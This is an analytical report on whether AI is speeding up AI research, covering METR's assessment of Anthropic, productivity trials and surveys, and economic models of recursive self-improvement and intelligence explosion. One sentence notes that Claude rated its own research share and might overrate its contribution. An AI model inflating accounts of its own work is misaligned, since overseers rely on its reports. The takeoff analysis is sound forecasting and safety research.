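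The public trend also follows whichever company has the best model. A company that starts behind can progress much faster than the leader without affecting the trend until it catches up. Suppose the leader has a score of 150 and gains 15 points a year, while a rival at 140 gains 27. The rival catches up after ten months, and until then the public trend stays at 15 points a year.

OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose at about the same rate as the public index, which suggests that the acceleration may not extend to the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic build their indices differently, which may explain part of the gap between their results. Still, METR's result covers only Anthropic and doesn't establish that AI progress in general has doubled in pace.

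A single large improvement could also look like a lasting acceleration. If Anthropic's models had kept gaining 14 points a year and one model had added an extra 13, the average gain for that year would be 27 points, or 1.9 times the old rate. Growth would then return to 14 points a year. Only later models' scores can distinguish the two cases, so Models 2, 3 and 4 are valuable evidence even though they have little effect on the headline figure. Zvi's case against a one-off jump relies on such models, but their scores span only a few months, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 shows how imprecise the estimate of the new slope is.

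### From faster tasks to faster progress

AI can make many research tasks much faster and still have little effect on the pace of progress. Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for coding and five for everything else, and AI makes coding ten times faster. Coding then takes half a day, so the project takes 5.5 days and goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take five days, so faster coding could at most double the project's speed.

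Better models also depend on more than faster researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from a doubling of overall progress and works backwards to how much help researchers would need from AI to achieve it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

She first separates software from hardware. Capabilities grow because companies find better methods and use more training compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total rate of growth. They have to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds.

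The second step accounts for the compute researchers need to test their ideas, which AI does not increase by writing code faster. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so software progress speeds up by only the square root of the speed-up in labour. Tripling the pace of software progress would then take nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, she gives a range of four to nine.

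Her last step accounts for faster research using up the easier ideas sooner. Staying at the new pace for months therefore takes more and more labour, which raises her estimate to about ten, although she considers much higher or lower values plausible. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams lose time coordinating and some work has to happen in sequence.

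The table applies the first two steps, assuming that software and training compute used to contribute equally to progress.

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of capabilities overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The first row is the ten-day project. Making half of a researcher's work ten times faster speeds up capabilities by less than 20%.

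The last row uses a figure from informal Slack polls at Anthropic. Staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express adds that this was twice the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra notes that the figure is close to her own estimate of ten.

The agreement is weak confirmation, because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, since staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. If an analysis that used to take someone a day and a half now takes an hour, they may sincerely report a 12-fold gain, even if the rest of their week goes as slowly as before.

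An earlier claim also met with doubt. Anthropic's staff had reported a median fourfold productivity gain in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of that figure, in which the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI help but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

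### Kwa's estimate from code output

Counts of finished work avoid some of the problems of self-reports. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

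Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase implies for research. He divides a researcher's output into code and everything else, and combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics. If coding used to take a share β of the researcher's time, and AI raises the output of code by a factor M but does nothing for other work, total research output rises by

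U = M^β

With half of the time spent on coding and eight times as much code, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This is more than the limit of two in the ten-day project, because that example assumed that every project needs a fixed amount of code. Kwa assumes that researchers can use more of whatever has become easier to produce. For instance, they might run ten versions of an experiment instead of spending a day working out which one to run. The eightfold increase favours his assumption. If the amount of code per project were fixed, code output could grow only as fast as research output, so at most twofold.

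Nobody knows how easily code can replace other research work, so Kwa tried a range of values. If code is a poor substitute, an eightfold increase implies that AI has sped up coding far more, about 23-fold in one of his cases, and that researchers spend the time they save on other work. If it is a good substitute, a speed-up of about fivefold is enough, because researchers move most of their hours into coding. A larger speed-up therefore goes with less time spent coding, and these two effects almost cancel out, so the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91. This stability is partly luck, since the effects cancel best when M is close to e², or about 7.4.

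Kwa also considered that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. A bigger worry is that AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though Kwa calls that estimate sketchy. Dividing the eightfold figure by 1.8 lowers the estimated gain in research output to about twofold.

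Kwa doubts that wordy code explains most of the increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times that level in early 2026 and later to eight times. Researchers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as a web page for following a long experiment, or write more code because they enjoy working with AI. Taking this into account, Kwa estimates the gain from coding tools at about 2.5 times.

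He states at the top of the analysis that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no human besides him did. The most important input may be β, the share of a researcher's time spent coding, which he set at 0.5 after asking people what seemed reasonable. If it were 0.3, the first formula would give 1.9 instead of 2.83.

In the table above, a gain of 2.5 makes capabilities improve about 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's range. The help AI gave with coding in spring 2026 is therefore not enough to explain a doubling. But Kwa assumed that AI helped with nothing else, and Anthropic finished training Models 2, 3 and 4 after the period his data cover. If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share of it, AI must now be helping a great deal with other parts of research, or the newest models must be much more useful than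 earlier ones.

Kwa's figure for a doubling is much lower than Cotra's. He cites a formula from Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with the 0.55th power of the speed-up in labour, so making labour 3.5 times as fast doubles the pace of research. Cotra's figure is for doubling the growth of capabilities, which also depends on training compute. Anyone comparing claims of a "twofold speed-up" has to check whether each refers to a person's work, to research or to improvement in the models.

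### Trials and surveys

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure how much AI helps, since it compares similar tasks done with and without it. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

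That result describes the tools of early 2025 and can't be applied to those of late 2026. But it still shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, which is a good reason to discount the 12-fold figure.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect or slowed developers slightly.

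METR considers these numbers a likely lower bound, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 90% of the time on two of them and 5% on the rest. If she withholds those two, the measured saving is 5%, while the true average is 22%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from joining.

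The trials also provide little evidence about AI companies. An open-source developer maintaining familiar code does different work from a researcher who designs and runs experiments, and Anthropic's staff use models that nobody outside the company has. METR has considered shorter trials with higher pay, as well as assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. But fewer people will agree to work without the tools as they become more useful.

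Surveys avoid that problem but again depend on unreliable self-reports. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents said AI had raised the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2 and its speed by a factor of three. Speed can rise more than value because people use some of the time they save on less important things. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, during METR's first trial, which found a slowdown. They estimated a factor of 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 a year later.

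### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic has raised its estimates of how much AI is speeding up progress several times in 2026. In April, it wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that the speed-up from AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling, and that AI helped mostly with engineering and less with research judgement. By late September, according to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more.

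Anthropic's August statement was the most contentious. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), the company acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but put the factor below two. Brinsa writes that the private version, which METR could read, was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two.

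METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL, METR concluded overall that the public report understated the acceleration at the time.

This mattered because Anthropic has tied safety commitments to a doubling in the pace of progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automating research is a plausible cause.

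In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it poor evidence about the level of risk.

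In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's evidence tends to support her view, but it does not rule out a factor of 1.3 or 1.6, either of which would be too low to meet the threshold. The result also depends on which earlier period counts as having the fastest sustained rate. The policy uses the fastest period as its baseline, which makes the test stricter than a comparison with an average year.

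Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so if Claude tends to overrate its contribution, that would raise the figure.

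Even an accurate index measures only who does the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% took no human time and the rest went no faster than before, research would speed up by a factor of about 1.35. The true effect could be larger, because AI also assists with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, if Claude mostly leads projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own, fuller analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands in relation to its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. The analysis would be most useful for evidence of how much of the acceleration is due to AI, since METR could not show that.

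### OpenAI's claims and a test of open-ended research

OpenAI has published less about its overall pace and more about what its models can do. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

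OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. In the framework's April 2025 version, a model reaches that level when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such help could speed up research considerably or hardly at all, depending on how much of the work an engineer can take over. Neither the rating nor the intern claim measures how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

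Kirgis and colleagues tested the part of research that these claims leave to people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

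Two papers are a small sample, the authors were judging answers to their own questions, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since. Still, the outcome fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that agents working alone will soon contribute more. An agent that can't complete a study by itself may still save its supervisor weeks of programming, so AI could be speeding up research a lot despite failures like these. The failures do suggest that people still have to choose the questions and judge the results. While that is true, the hours they spend on this limit the gain, as the five days of other work did in the ten-day project.

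## Working out whether the speed-up can sustain itself

METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. From here the pace could fall back, hold at the new level or keep rising. The outcome depends largely on how strongly better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

The strength of this feedback loop is how much further improvement each 1% improvement in software produces through research. At a strength of 0.5, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.5%, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Progress then settles at twice the rate it would have had without the loop. At a strength of 0.2, the total is 1.25%, so progress settles at a rate 25% higher than without the loop. Above 1, each round adds more than the last, and progress keeps accelerating even if the company never hires another person or buys another chip. *The Economics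 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a self-sustaining acceleration.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion may not follow, because each improvement can be harder to find than the last.

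### The research equation

Economists describe this tension with a standard equation, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Applied to AI software, it reads

g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where A is the level of software, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how far extra effort helps. At λ = 0.7, doubling the effort raises growth by 62%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the same effort produces half the growth once software is twice as good.

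Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, those computers can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation then simplifies to g = k · A^(λ−β), and whether the speed-up can sustain itself depends on whether λ is larger than β. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

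| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in doubling time at each step | 13% shorter | 23% longer |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 7.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 39 months |
| All ten doublings | about 3 years | about 15 years |

Research is fully automated in both columns, and both start at the same speed. In the left column, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 46 months. *the ai explosion might never happen* adds that returns would worsen before software became infinitely good.

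The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When research is fully automated on fixed computers, r is also the strength of the loop. For a given r, the values of λ and β still affect how sharply progress speeds up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) follows most economists in capping λ at 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last.

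A one-off boost, by contrast, raises growth only temporarily. Suppose AI doubles researchers' output and then stops getting better, while companies keep expanding their research as before. Growth jumps at first, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so it drifts back to its old rate. The lasting gain is r extra doublings of software efficiency. If r is 1 and software becomes three times as efficient each year, that is a head start of about seven and a half months.

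The equation also assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately, but developers must first train and deploy a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If λ = 1.2, β = 1, the generation time is fixed and software doubles in the first generation, it would grow by factors of 2.15, 2.34 and 2.59 in the next three, so progress would still accelerate.

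### How well anyone knows the returns

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, gets 1.07 and compares it with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues for computer chess, Davidson and Houlden for computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill for both computer vision and language models. Another earlier estimate, by Eth and Davidson, is a range drawn from several fields.

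| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |

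Most of the central values are above 1, the threshold between a loop that takes off and one that fades. But only one range lies wholly above 1, so the evidence leaves both outcomes possible.

The weakest input is the rate of software growth. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for all methods together. If research effort triples each year, a 1.5-fold gain gives an r of 0.37 and a tenfold gain gives 2.1. The figures for research effort are also rough, because they rely on company headcounts, which include people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research.

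Past returns may also not hold if compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that new algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. If new algorithms help only in larger training runs, software progress would stall soon after training compute stopped growing, whatever r had been before. But researchers may have found such algorithms because companies kept enlarging their training runs and wanted methods to suit them. If compute were fixed, researchers might look for different kinds of algorithms.

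Tadepalli's larger contribution is to split the loop into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The split addresses a problem with the standard equation, in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that equation, some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

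For the speed-up to sustain itself, efficiency and capability each need returns above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must still do delay the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This puts the returns for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold. The returns for efficiency are 1.07, as in the table. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

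Efficiency was the more limiting condition in 80% of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Another year of rapidly lengthening time horizons would therefore hardly change the result. Knowing how fast the cost of a fixed piece of AI work is falling would resolve more of the uncertainty than knowing all the other inputs combined.

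### Whether experiments hold research back

Tadepalli's calculation leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments. If a company has a million AI researchers but can test only as many ideas as before, most of those researchers may add little.

How much they add depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and when it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. The table shows how much research output rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, if both start with equal weight.

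| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what a speed-up driven by software alone would need to sustain itself. If labour and compute are substitutes, λ has to exceed β, as in the simple equation. If the elasticity between them is exactly 1, with equal weights, r would have to exceed 2, and none of the central values above does. If labour and compute are complements, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

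They then estimated the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58.

But an experiment on a frontier model needs more compute each year, because the models keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, they found that the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, and their estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A thousandfold increase in AI labour would transform research if the first estimate is right, but would achieve nothing without more experiments if the second is.

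Both estimates are weak evidence, because they rest on 27 observations from four firms. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm and year, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of their second regression, which makes a close fit almost automatic. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, it could distort both results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

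The case for rapid progress rests on how people would use abundant labour. More researchers can design an experiment more carefully, discard bad ideas before testing them, and use small models to learn what would otherwise require a large one. Forethought, a research organisation where Tom Davidson works, has made the main case for a self-sustaining loop. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from a system that can handle the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing the questions to testing and refining new models. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, defines software broadly to include synthetic data, improvements made after the main training run, and better ways to use compute while a model is running. Many of these need no new frontier training run, so experiments on them could be cheaper.

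Davidson says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI copies. He thinks capabilities could grow a thousandfold within a year, which is about ten doublings. If he means the level of software, the λ = 1.2 series above fits ten doublings into a year only if the first takes about two months.

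The finding by Gundlach and colleagues weakens the case for learning from small models. If the benefits of the most valuable algorithms appear only at large scale, small experiments will miss many of them. Forethought's argument is more convincing for work such as making models cheaper to run, where small tests are usually reliable, than for new model designs.

### Davidson's model and its update

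Davidson's 2023 takeoff model combines these pieces in a simulation of the economy. Effective compute grows as companies spend more and as research improves chips and algorithms. The model estimates the share of tasks AI can do from the effective compute of the largest training run. In Davidson's central estimate, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes a 100-fold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase. Automating tasks adds to the research effort and attracts investment, so effective compute grows faster in the next round.

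The original model reached full automation in about 2040. The update of 2025 changed two inputs:

- Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, where Davidson had assumed 2.5-fold. By itself this moves full automation to late 2034.
- AI of late 2024 can automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. This cuts the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to about 2 × 10³², and by itself moves the date to 2032.

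With both changes, the model gives a date of late 2028. The update also includes scenarios in which growth slows for financial reasons. Their dates range from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

The feedback loop has little to do with this shift. The update puts the systems of late 2024 at roughly 10²⁷ effective operations, so the remaining gap is about 200,000-fold. Growth of 12-fold a year would close it in just under five years, near the end of 2029, without any help from AI. At 2.5-fold a year it would take 13 years. The scenarios come from spreadsheets that omit most of the model's feedback loops, and AI's contribution was added by hand. Someone who doubts that AI research can sustain itself could still accept a date around 2030, provided compute and algorithms keep growing at the recent pace.

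The loop matters more for what happens afterwards. In the update's central run, algorithms become one to ten million times more efficient in the two years around full automation. That result depends on the returns to research staying high over a range where nobody has measured them.

The 2.5% is a judgement, which the update's author admits is hard to ground in data. In the central scenario, AI would be able to automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its research, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because people still supervise that work and the model counts only tasks that AI can take over.

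### The AI Futures model

In December 2025 the group behind AI 2027 released the AI Futures model, which replaces Davidson's curve with METR's time horizons. It extends the horizon trend until AI can do all of a company's coding, adjusting for slower growth in compute and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that later doublings are easier.

The next stage of the model concerns research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding soon stops helping much, because a company can run only so many experiments. That bottleneck remains in the model, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. If a company has enough compute to test only one idea in ten, a system that reliably picks the best idea raises output without any extra compute.

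In the fastest simulated takeoffs, research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without further gains in coding or compute. In the slowest, the feedback loop fades, and AI needs more compute to get much beyond the best human researchers. With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, AI went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

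There is little evidence on how fast taste improves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This is some progress on the relevant skill, but Anthropic was testing its own model, and two data points can't show whether taste is improving faster than ideas are getting harder to find.

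The model predicted fully automated coding in 2032, three to five years later than the group's earlier model. The group attributed the change mainly to better modelling, especially of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less to new evidence. Changing the model's structure can evidently move the forecast by years even when the data stay almost the same. Changing the setting for whether horizon doublings get easier also moves the predicted date of superintelligence by more than a decade.

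### Cunningham's threshold

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research, by multiplying the returns to research, how much research effort responds to more capable AI, and how much capability responds to better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration when the product exceeds 1.

They set the returns at 1. For the last quantity they use Epoch AI's data, in which multiplying compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the ECI, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15%.

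To see how close companies are to a self-sustaining speed-up, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They treat AI's help as close to zero at the start of that period and use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview as an upper estimate of AI's help at the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop is "not currently strong enough" but appears to be strengthening.

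The same formula gives a strength for other estimates of AI's help.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 0.37 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12-fold | 17% | 1.01 |

The lowest figure is the bottom of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, and 2.5 is the estimate by Kwa (2026) for coding tools at Anthropic. The 12-fold gain comes from Anthropic's later Slack polls. It would just meet the condition if it were spread over these 16 points, but it describes a more capable internal model, so it should be spread over more than 16. All four figures may also be too high, because the formula uses the gain in all research effort, including experiments, not just in people's work.

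Changing either of two assumptions could reverse the conclusion. If algorithms are improving tenfold a year, the returns are 2.1 instead of 1, and a fourfold gain gives a strength of about 1.2. The average over 16 points can also obscure a steep recent rise. Suppose AI doubled research effort over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

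Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to divert that much compute from other research unless it found the help valuable, though the starting share may have been tiny.

They also describe how a loop can pass the threshold and then stall. AI may speed up only part of the work, such as improving the low-level code that runs on chips. If that code already uses 50% of what a chip can do, even a perfect version would run only twice as fast. Progress would speed up, then slow again once other parts of the work became the limit.

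### Naam's larger shortfall

Naam is more sceptical, calculating that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, AI would then have raised research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That is close to the lower survey answers and well below Kwa's estimate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI helps researchers today.

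Naam supports his view with evidence about how well models work without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Anthropic's chart of its own research showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks but completing none of them by itself. A system that builds its successor would have to complete many long tasks in sequence with few mistakes, and Naam sees no sign that this is near.

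These facts matter more for the loop's future than for its present strength. Supervised AI can already save researchers a lot of time, but the hours researchers can work limit further gains. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that the loop's strength will soon pass 1, but a weaker reason to put it as low as 0.1 now.

He also expects superhuman results in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar position. They distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that the economy needs, and the loop requires only the narrow ones. Progress on programming and mathematics benchmarks could therefore accelerate for years while progress on work that is harder to check continues at its old pace.

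### What METR's finding changes

Both calculations date from September 2026, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. METR did not estimate the loop's strength, but its figures imply a value if the pace has settled. By those figures, Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old rate with AI's help and would be about 1.2 times without it. AI has therefore multiplied the pace by about 1.6, which corresponds to a strength of roughly 0.4. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration across METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the strength is between about 0.2 and 0.5.

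This does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, because the pace can double without the loop being anywhere near the threshold. It is harder to reconcile with Naam's estimate, which fits only if the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range.

The pace may not have settled, however, because a loop takes time to have its full effect. In its first year, a strong loop can look like a weaker one that has already had its full effect. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks the other possible causes may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. Together with AI's growing share, this suggests more than a single boost, but it doesn't show whether the loop is above or below 1.

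CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year. This is some evidence against the view that the need for experiments will soon stop the gains, but the analysis behind it is not public. It also concerns a company whose computing power keeps growing, whereas Whitfill and Wu ask what happens when compute for experiments is fixed. CNA also reports METR's caution that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training a model, which supports Naam's view on autonomy.

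One reason for the AI Futures model's later dates is that it lowered the speed-up expected before AI can do all the coding. The finding weakens that reason, because METR's central estimate is that the pace at Anthropic has already almost doubled while people still direct the work.

A better test would follow one company's rate of progress alongside its staff, compute for experiments and spending on running AI. If the rate kept rising while those inputs grew no faster than before, the loop would probably be near or above 1. If the rate levelled off, even at two or three times the old rate, the loop would be below 1. Companies have these numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish most of them.

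### Loops that run through money and chips

AI progress could sustain its own acceleration even if software alone falls short of the threshold. Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of economic loops like this one add to the strength of the software loop. If software contributes 0.4, the other loops have to contribute the remaining 0.6. Forethought describes two more routes, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them.

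These loops would relieve the shortage of experiments that may limit software, but they are slower, because a new chip or factory takes much longer to produce than a new algorithm. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors still fund most of the companies' spending. For now, the economic loop depends largely on expectations of future revenue, and investors, chip factories and power supplies limit how far it can drive progress.

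## Checking whether compute, money and power can keep growing

AI progress has been steady because its inputs have grown exponentially. Ideas get harder to find, so even a constant rate of improvement takes ever more effort. If effort stopped growing and both exponents in the research equation were 1, each doubling of software would take twice as long as the one before.

Slower growth in these inputs could cancel out AI's help with research. METR's figures imply that AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by about 1.6. Suppose compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, and growth in compute falls by half. If algorithms keep improving as before, the pace drops by a quarter, which still leaves it 20% higher than it would be without either the slowdown or AI's help. But if algorithmic progress also halves, because researchers can run fewer new experiments, the pace ends up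 20% lower than that baseline.

### Computing power

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, so nobody outside the companies can confirm that the trend held in 2026.

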